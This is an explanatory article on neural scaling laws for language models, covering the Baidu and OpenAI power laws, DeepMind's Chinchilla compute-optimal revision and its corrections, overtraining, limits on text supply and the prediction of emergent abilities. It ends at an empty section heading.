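# Scaling laws in AI: the power laws and the forecasts built on them

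## What a scaling law is and how the first ones were measured

In machine learning, a scaling law is a measured relation between a neural network's error after training and the resources used to train it: the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. As these resources grow, the error falls along a curve regular enough to extrapolate. Researchers can train a series of small networks, fit a line to the results, and estimate how a much larger network will perform before training it. Companies that build language models plan their training runs this way, and people who forecast the arrival of more capable AI have used the same curves.

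Discussions of scaling often combine three claims that need separate evidence: that prediction error falls predictably, that abilities improve as the error falls, and that either trend can be used to predict when future AI advances will occur. The first broad measurements, published between 2017 and 2020, cover only prediction error.

### Loss, compute and power laws

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and general stage of training, the model works through a large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a 50% probability would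 have a loss of 0.69 nats, while one that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss.

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens, and C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For a standard language model, a rule of thumb relates the three: C ≈ 6ND. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A single training pass over 23 billion tokens with a 1.5-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 2 × 10^20 operations.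 This is about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, a unit researchers often use for the work of a machine doing 10^15 operations a second for a day.

A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form of a scaling law as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

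where C can stand for compute, data or model size, L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches, A is a constant and α is the exponent, which sets how steeply the curve falls. Subtract the floor and plot the rest on logarithmic axes, and the result is a straight line with slope −α. The slope can differ from one experimental regime to another, so the formula is a local description of data and no theorem.

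The exponents for language models are small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that made the subject famous, reported an exponent of 0.050 for compute. At that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times, whereas with an exponent of 0.5 it would take four times.

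### Baidu's learning curves

Power-law learning curves were already known. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text, and the errors seem to have fallen according to a power law. But nobody had shown that deep networks behave this way in general. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu tested whether they do. They used roughly 50 years of GPU time on machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.

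In each field, they took a leading network design and drew nested samples from its training set, containing about 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on of the data. For each sample, they searched for the network size with the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples. Then they plotted that error against the amount of data.

Every field gave a power law. The exponents, however, were nothing like the 0.5 or 1 that most earlier theory had derived:

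| Field | Exponent for training data |
|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | 0.066 |
| Language modelling, by character | about 0.094 |
| Machine translation | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 |
| Image classification (error of the top guess) | 0.309 |

Language sits at the bottom, so it is the field in which extra data buys the least proportional improvement.

More surprisingly, Hestness and colleagues found that only the task changed the exponent, and network design did not. When they compared quite different architectures within a field, the better ones had error lower by a fixed percentage at every data size. Two language-model architectures with very different internal wiring had almost exactly the same exponent, as did two speech recognisers. Switching the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, lowered the character-model curve by about 5% and barely changed its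 exponent.

They also described where the power law stops. With very little data a network can only guess, and their image classifiers did no better than chance below roughly 25 pictures per category. With enough data, the error should stop falling once it reaches an irreducible level. They confirmed this on toy problems, but none of their real tasks came near that level.

On the largest samples, the measured error tended to drift above the line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor tuning and closed most of the gap by adjusting the training settings. They were probably right, since large networks are harder to train. Still, a researcher who treats every departure from the line as a fault to repair may find a straight line even where the true relationship is curved.

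### OpenAI's laws for language models

The Baidu curves plotted error against the amount of data, with model size adjusted to suit. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) fitted error as a joint function of data and model size. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues added compute and focused on one kind of network, the transformer, which underlies nearly all large language models.

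They trained on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, about 23 billion tokens in all. The models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. The parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trend came out much cleaner without them. Each law describes what happens when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful:

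| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens (D) | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute (C), spent in the best way | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

The last two columns follow from the exponents by arithmetic.

The breadth of evidence for these laws varies. The parameter law covers six orders of magnitude, while the data law covers a little over two and fit poorly at the smallest data sizes. The compute law is partly a reconstruction. Its exponent of 0.050 includes a correction for the number of tokens the models processed between updates, and the uncorrected runs gave 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues also left one-layer networks out of the compute fit because the step from one layer to two produced a visible bump in the curve. The main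 result still holds despite these limitations, and a power law fitted their points far better than a logarithm did.

As in Baidu's experiments, design details mattered little. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the parameter count fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A wide 6-layer network came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one. The type of network did matter somewhat. LSTMs, the older recurrent design Baidu had used for language, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones, where a model needs to use text from much earlier in the passage. The laws also held on other kinds of text. As models trained only on the web pages grew, their loss on books and Wikipedia also fell, staying higher than on web pages by a roughly constant margin.

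Kaplan and colleagues used these fits to work out how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Larger models learned more from each token, so the model size N that gave the lowest loss for a given compute C grew quickly, as N ∝ C^0.73, while the data grew only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times larger but would train on only about twice as much text. They also recommended stopping training early, when the loss was still about 10% above what the model would eventually reach. They estimated that reaching a given loss this way would take 65% less compute than training a smaller model until its loss had almost stopped falling. OpenAI ran the first large test of the laws later that year with GPT-3, and the advice on model size stood until DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022.

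At Baidu, Hestness and colleagues had found that the size of the best network for a word-prediction task grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data, so a model twice as large needs nearly three times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much text to avoid overfitting, that is, fitting the quirks of its training set. They noted the disagreement but did not resolve it.

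### The contradiction in the equations

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending, but they noticed that two of their laws could not both hold forever. If someone follows the advice and adds data slowly, as about C^0.26, the data law says the loss can fall no faster than D^(−0.095), however large the model. The lowest loss the data allows therefore falls only as about C^(−0.03), while the compute law has the loss falling as C^(−0.050). The compute law's line starts higher but is steeper, so the two must eventually cross. Past the crossing, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

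They estimated that the crossing would occur at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, with a loss near 1.7 nats per token. Because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way, they gave an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction. At least one of the laws had to fail at or before that point. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in the text, in which case 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of language.

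Two power laws with different slopes must cross, but the estimate of where they cross is much less certain, because it depends on how slowly the data grows. A recipe that added text faster would move the crossing to a much larger scale. Kaplan's formula gives a loss of about 2.3 nats for the largest model in the study. Half of that is 1.15, well below the level at which the laws had to break. The halving figures in the table above, including the "million times", therefore illustrate the slope, not an improvement anyone should expect to achieve.

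Another weakness of the equations is that they let the loss fall towards zero, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that it cannot. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, an openly published family of language models, with and without a term for irreducible loss, the floor that the loss cannot fall below. Leaving the term out cut the estimated exponent nearly in half and made the fit almost ten times worse. Because the original equations lack this term, an exponent like 0.076 describes the fall of the total loss, and it will look small beside later exponents that describe only the part above the floor. The floor also means that the straight line on logarithmic axes should be a gentle curve.

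### Why power laws appear at all

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they lacked "a solid theoretical understanding" of any of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws. Researchers have since proposed several theories to explain them.

The most popular explanation for the power law is that it comes from the data. Word frequencies follow a power law called Zipf's law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. If a network learns common things before rare ones, and their frequencies follow a power law, then the remaining error should follow one too. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this as a leading hypothesis, but warns that the exponents may not be universal and that the power-law form may be an artifact of overly constrained fits.

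Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived a number from the idea that can be checked. Their theory requires two measurements of a body of text. One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which they found to be roughly as n^(−β). The other is how much the next token's unpredictability drops as the reader sees more of the preceding text. The gap between that unpredictability and its lower limit shrinks as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of preceding tokens seen.

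In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A model can learn only from correlations stronger than this noise, so earlier tokens beyond a certain distance, the horizon, don't help it. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) puts the horizon at P^(1/(2β)). More data extends the horizon, and the unpredictability that remains there sets the loss. Substituting the horizon for n in n^(−γ) shows that the loss above the floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

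For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written tales, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers on both, and the learning curves fell at rates compatible with the predictions. This is a success for the theory, since nobody adjusted it to fit those curves. The test is perhaps a little less independent than it sounds, because the researchers could not measure the unpredictability of long passages directly and estimated γ from the losses of trained language models. However, different network designs gave nearly the same value, as they should if γ is a property of the text.

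The theory covers only the data law, not the parameter or compute laws. It also assumes that a network quickly makes good use of everything inside its horizon, which seems to hold for transformers but should fail for shallow networks. The tests reached horizons of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while commercial models handle a hundred thousand or more. For model size, the data-side account has so far been worked out only for toy models. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how error depends on the width of a very simple network that predicts each word from the one before, given Zipf-like frequencies.

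Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss would still follow a power law when the data contained none. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, generated random walks on it, and trained small transformers to predict each next step. Nothing in this data follows a power law, since the points have similar numbers of links and the influence of a walk's past positions fades exponentially. The loss still fell as a power law in both model size and the amount of data. The power-law fits had less squared error than the best exponential curves, by a factor of about 7 for model size and about 24 for data.

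So power laws in the data are not necessary for a scaling law, but this weakens the data-side account less than it first appears. A program that counted the walker's steps would also improve as a power law, with an exponent of 1, because its sampling error shrinks that way. For language, a theory has to explain why the exponent has its particular small value. The data clearly influenced that value. As Barkeshli and colleagues moved from simple word-pair statistics towards real text, the exponent for model size dropped from about 1 to about 0.5. They showed that a popular explanation is incomplete, but they did not offer a mechanism to replace it. Their finding is compatible with that of Cagnetta and colleagues, who explain the value of one exponent on two collections of text.

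A sharper conflict comes from *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), which argues that the exponents are fixed and depend little on the data. Its main mechanism is the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. To become nearly certain of one token, the network has to make its scores very large. Varied data always contains near-ties between the top two candidates, so the loss shrinks only as 1/s, where s is the scale of the scores. The training signal that enlarges the scores is the slope of that curve, 1/s², so it weakens as they grow. As a result, the scores increase as the cube root of training time, and the loss falls as time to the power −1/3. In the Pythia models, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) found scores growing at about the predicted rate in some attention heads, the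 parts of a transformer that pick out which earlier tokens to use, but not in the output layer.

Using further arguments about width and depth, Liu and Gore arrive at exponents of 1/3 for data, 1/3 for model size and 1/6 for compute, all for loss above the floor. As support, they cite two fits to the Chinchilla models, which give data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37. Both are near 1/3, but the fits use essentially the same runs, so they test the prediction only loosely.

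One third is also far from 0.185 and 0.141. Part of the gap may arise because Cagnetta and colleagues gave their models ample compute and limited text, whereas Liu and Gore have in mind large runs that pass over each token once. Better-chosen text could make the curve steeper if the text sets the exponent. If the softmax sets it, changes to data and design can only lower the curve by a constant factor, which is all that better architectures did in the Baidu experiments.

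## Dividing computation between model size and data: the Chinchilla revision

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between model size and data. Since C ≈ 6ND, doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the model can train on. Loss suffers if the model is too large to train on enough text or too small to learn well from the text it gets. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that it heavily favoured model size, and developers followed them. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

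Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were far too large for the compute spent on them. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, so a model twice as large needs twice as much text.

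### Three estimates of the best split

For their first method, they trained each of a range of model sizes four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and plotted loss against compute for every run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss. Fitting a power law to the sizes of these models gave N ∝ C^0.50.

The second method used nine fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations. The researchers trained models of many sizes at each budget, giving the smaller models more tokens so that every run at that budget used the same compute. The final loss within each budget fell and then rose as model size increased, so they fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. Across the nine budgets, this optimal size N grew with compute C as N ∝ C^0.49.

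The third method fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" models the loss as L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters predicts worse than an ideal one. The third is the loss added by training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. The fit implies that the optimal model size grows with training compute C as N ∝ C^0.46.

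The exponents for data are one minus those for model size, or 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data, and the gap widens as compute grows. With a thousand times the compute, their rule gives a model about 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times as much text, whereas equal scaling increases both by a factor of about 32.

### Deriving the optimum

The formula gives the best split in a few lines. Replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N once the budget is fixed:

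L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In other words, at the optimum a 1% larger model and 1% more data would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both N and D grow as the square root of compute. If one penalty shrinks more slowly than the other, the resource that reduces it has to grow faster to keep the two sides balanced.

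When parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, their ratio stays constant. The first method puts it close to 20 tokens per parameter, so a 1-billion-parameter model should train on 20.2 billion tokens and a 1-trillion-parameter model on 21.2 trillion. Gopher's training budget was 5.76 × 10^23 operations. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives 120N² = 5.76 × 10^23, so N is about 69 billion parameters and D about 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had about four times as many parameters and was trained on less than a quarter as many tokens.

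### The test against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model and called it Chinchilla. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%.

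Chinchilla also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this less weight because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages.

Chinchilla also used a better optimizer than Gopher and a slightly different tokenizer, and some of the gain must come from those changes. The comparison included only two large runs, with none at intermediate scales. Still, Chinchilla beat a model four times its size on nearly everything, which is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget.

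### Why Kaplan's answer differed

Both groups trained transformers on web text and fitted power laws. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the gap between the exponents, 0.73 and 0.50, came partly from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, on a schedule fixed in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. The loss early in such a run is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end at that point, so short training looked worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between model size and data.

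Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to the embeddings, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their parameter counts. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but they estimate that embeddings make up half of a model with 20 million parameters. They took the formula fitted to the Chinchilla runs, rewrote it to exclude embedding parameters and simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes. The relation between compute and the best model size became a curve, and a straight line fitted to the simulated points had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the constants they used.

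They then trained five models, all under 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's kind of learning-rate schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation requires it to fall.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated Kaplan's experiment with over 900 training runs and applied the corrections one after another. They started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, because the better-known 0.73 already includes an adjustment for batch size, the number of tokens processed between updates.

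| Cumulative correction | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 data | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb data |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's setup) | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

During warmup, the opening stretch of training, the learning rate climbs from near zero. In Kaplan's experiments, warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models would otherwise have reached their best stopping point before then, so the long warmup made them need more text. This inflated the best amount of data at small compute budgets, which made that amount seem to grow more slowly as budgets increased.

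Both 2024 papers reject the schedule explanation, and the evidence supports them. In the last row of the table, the learning rate never decays, yet the exponent is still about 0.5. The Chinchilla split therefore does not depend on decay, although decay does lower the loss.

Pearce and Song consider the counting the main cause of the fall, whereas in the experiments of Porian and colleagues it accounts for less than half. The two papers disagree partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73 and never looked at the warmup. Each cause's share also depends on the order in which the corrections are made. Porian and colleagues probably have the fuller account, because their experiments used roughly a thousand times as much compute.

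All these distortions shrink as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues' results fit a straight line well over many orders of magnitude, but its slope was partly due to distortions in the small models, and extrapolating the line carried their effect to GPT-3's scale.

### Errors in the revised fits

The Chinchilla paper also contained a mistake. Its third method recommends much smaller models than the other two, about 40 billion parameters at Gopher's compute budget. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues investigated the discrepancy for the research group Epoch AI in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the raw data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again.

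"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" found that the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues fit the data poorly. Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which shifts the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. Their confidence interval for the exponent relating optimal model size to compute ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team has confirmed that the program stopped early.

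The corrected formula is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

It gives N ∝ C^0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, where the original constants implied about 70. So the correction brings the third method into line with the other two. At Gopher's budget, the derivation above now yields about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. The formula also shows where Gopher lost out:

| Model | Penalty for finite size (nats) | Penalty for finite data (nats) | Predicted loss (nats) |
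|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Even a reduction in loss this small takes a lot of compute. By the same formula, a run that divided its compute well between model size and data could have reached Gopher's loss with less than half of Gopher's compute.

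Other checks have also supported the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts printed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same networks, but the fitted ratio is near 20 with either set. They also altered the counts deliberately. Multiplying them all by a constant changed the ratio but did not make it vary with compute. Adding or subtracting a fixed number did make it vary with compute, and leaving out embeddings is roughly this kind of error. Liu and Gore applied the equal-compute method to 323 runs and got N ∝ C^0.52.

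That method has a bias too. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely used of the three, with Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users. Unless α and β are equal, the real loss curve is steeper on one side than the other, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola misses the true minimum. On noise-free data generated from the Chinchilla formula, the error is about 4% at most. It grows when the tested sizes are not centred on the optimum. On the published runs for Meta's Llama 3, fitting parabolas gives a recommended token count about 60% higher than fitting the formula directly. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, that would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million.

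Direct fits can also be unreliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated these fits far beyond the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread comes from incomplete optimization, but on synthetic data, even two fits within 1% of the best possible one gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

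If every model in a study has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the data cannot cleanly separate the size term from the data term. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that such fits predict poorly at other ratios. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that many omit details needed to check their conclusions. Estimates of the best ratio at a tested scale are therefore much more reliable than forecasts of the loss at hundreds of times that scale.

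### Training past the optimum

A 60% error in the data wastes only 6.5% of the compute because the valley is shallow near the bottom. Developers now exploit this on purpose. The Chinchilla rule minimises the cost of training alone, but a model also costs about 2N operations for every token it processes in use. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore minimise the sum

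6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

for a given loss. Take the optimal model for Gopher's budget and halve its size. By the corrected formula, the smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. Training then costs 26% more, but each token in use costs half as much, and the savings cover the extra cost after about 2 trillion tokens. In an example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer who expects 2 trillion tokens of use saves 17% of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer instead of a 13-billion one.

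They also trained 47 models to test whether very long training still helps. The loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, the longest run they tried, on a model with 150 million parameters. But it fell more slowly than predicted by formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, so the figures in the example above are probably a little optimistic.

Epoch AI has compiled the ratios for published models:

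| Model | Released | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 400 (active), 22 (all) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 484 (active), 16 (all) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Models of this kind have kept growing. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro of 2026 has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Hoffmann's rule came from models that use every parameter for every token, so it does not settle whether to count total or active parameters in these models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* counts active parameters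 and estimates that the ratio of tokens to parameters has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. The largest Llama model stayed much closer to 20 tokens per parameter than the smaller one did, since overtraining a model of that size would have been very expensive.

### The supply of text

A developer with 100 times the compute needs about 3.5 times as much text under Kaplan's rule and 10 times as much under Chinchilla's. Overtraining raises the requirement further, so the world's supply of text becomes a constraint. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by humans, after allowing for quality and repetition. The open models above from late 2024 and 2025 were trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion under Hoffmann's first method.

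Epoch AI's estimate is rough, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continue, developers will have used up the stock between 2026 and 2032. Training five times past the optimum brings the projected date to 2027. With compute-optimal training, there would be enough text for a run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which Epoch AI expected in 2028. In 2022, the group forecast that good text would run out by 2024. It moved the date later after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages work as well as curated sources, and that models can train on the same text several times.

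Developers who run out of text can still enlarge the model, which shrinks the size penalty but not the data penalty. Epoch AI calculates that, with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the gain from enlarging the model levels off at about what 100 times more compute would give if split optimally between model size and data.

Repeating the text helps up to a point. A common rule, from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), is that about four passes, or epochs, are nearly as good as fresh data. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared runs on repeated text with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for models trained at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300.

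Larger models can be trained for fewer epochs on a fixed collection of text before their loss starts to rise. In runs on the same text, the loss was lowest at about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and at 4 epochs for one with 2 billion. According to Chai and Xiong's fit, a collection of 500 million tokens supports a model of at most 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, and any further compute raises the loss, however it is divided between model size and epochs.

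They worked with small models and a single training recipe, so the limit may well change. Methods that reduce how much a network memorizes its training text can lower the loss attainable from a fixed collection. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore poses a different problem from Hoffmann's. It fixes the amount of unique text, treats compute as unlimited, and models the best loss that any training recipe can reach.

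## Abilities beyond training loss: task scores, reinforcement learning and thinking time

The laws described so far predict how well a model guesses the next token. A lower loss usually brings better results when people use models to answer questions, write programs and prove theorems, but the size of the improvement is harder to predict than the loss itself.

### Predicting scores from smaller models

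According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, measured on the company's own code, by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of much smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI then tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions and a program tests them. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the researchers extrapolated the average of −log(pass rate) over a set of problems, which behaves much like a loss. The predictions were good for most levels of difficulty, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, so the method works only on problems that small models sometimes solve, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest.

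In the "hindsight neglect" task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when the outcome was misleading, for example when someone takes terrible odds and happens to win. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones had done worse on this task. Extrapolating from them would have wrongly predicted a further decline for GPT-4, which got nearly every question right.

### Emergent abilities

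*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, had already collected many abrupt changes. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored near zero on simple arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

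In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A smooth improvement looks sudden because the scoring gives no credit for an answer with four correct tokens.

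"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the right choice ranks first. When GPT-3's arithmetic was rescored by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. The paper also produced apparent emergence in image networks on purpose by choosing a strict enough metric.

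This explains many jumps well and makes some of them predictable, since a developer who can extrapolate p can also calculate p^5. But the strict metric is often the one that matters, because someone who needs the product of two numbers has no use for an answer with only four of its five digits correct. The ability measured by that metric does appear quickly.

Smoother metrics do not always help either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced how multiple-choice scores lose their correlation with compute. On about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test, the log-probability a model gives to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. Rescaling the probabilities so that only the offered choices counted reduced the share of such questions to 40%. Converting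 the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4% but raises that of a wrong one from 1% to 5%, its loss on the right answer improves while its accuracy drops from one to zero. A forecaster would therefore also need scaling laws for the probabilities of the wrong answers. Switching to the Brier score, a smooth measure that also depends on those probabilities, did not solve this problem.

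Researchers usually predict a model's accuracy on each task from its loss by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the curve with a small neural network. The network takes a model's accuracies over the first fifth of its training run, plus the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens, and forecasts the accuracies for the rest of the run. Over 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the logistic curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss.

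Hu and colleagues argue that an average loss discards useful information, because two models can have the same average while making their errors on different tokens. That seems right, but most of the network's improvement over the logistic curve comes from seeing early accuracies. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the logistic curve was off by 4.0 points, the full network by 0.5, and a version given only the early accuracies, with no losses, by 0.9. Developers can't use early accuracies to make a forecast before they start the run.

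### Thinking for longer

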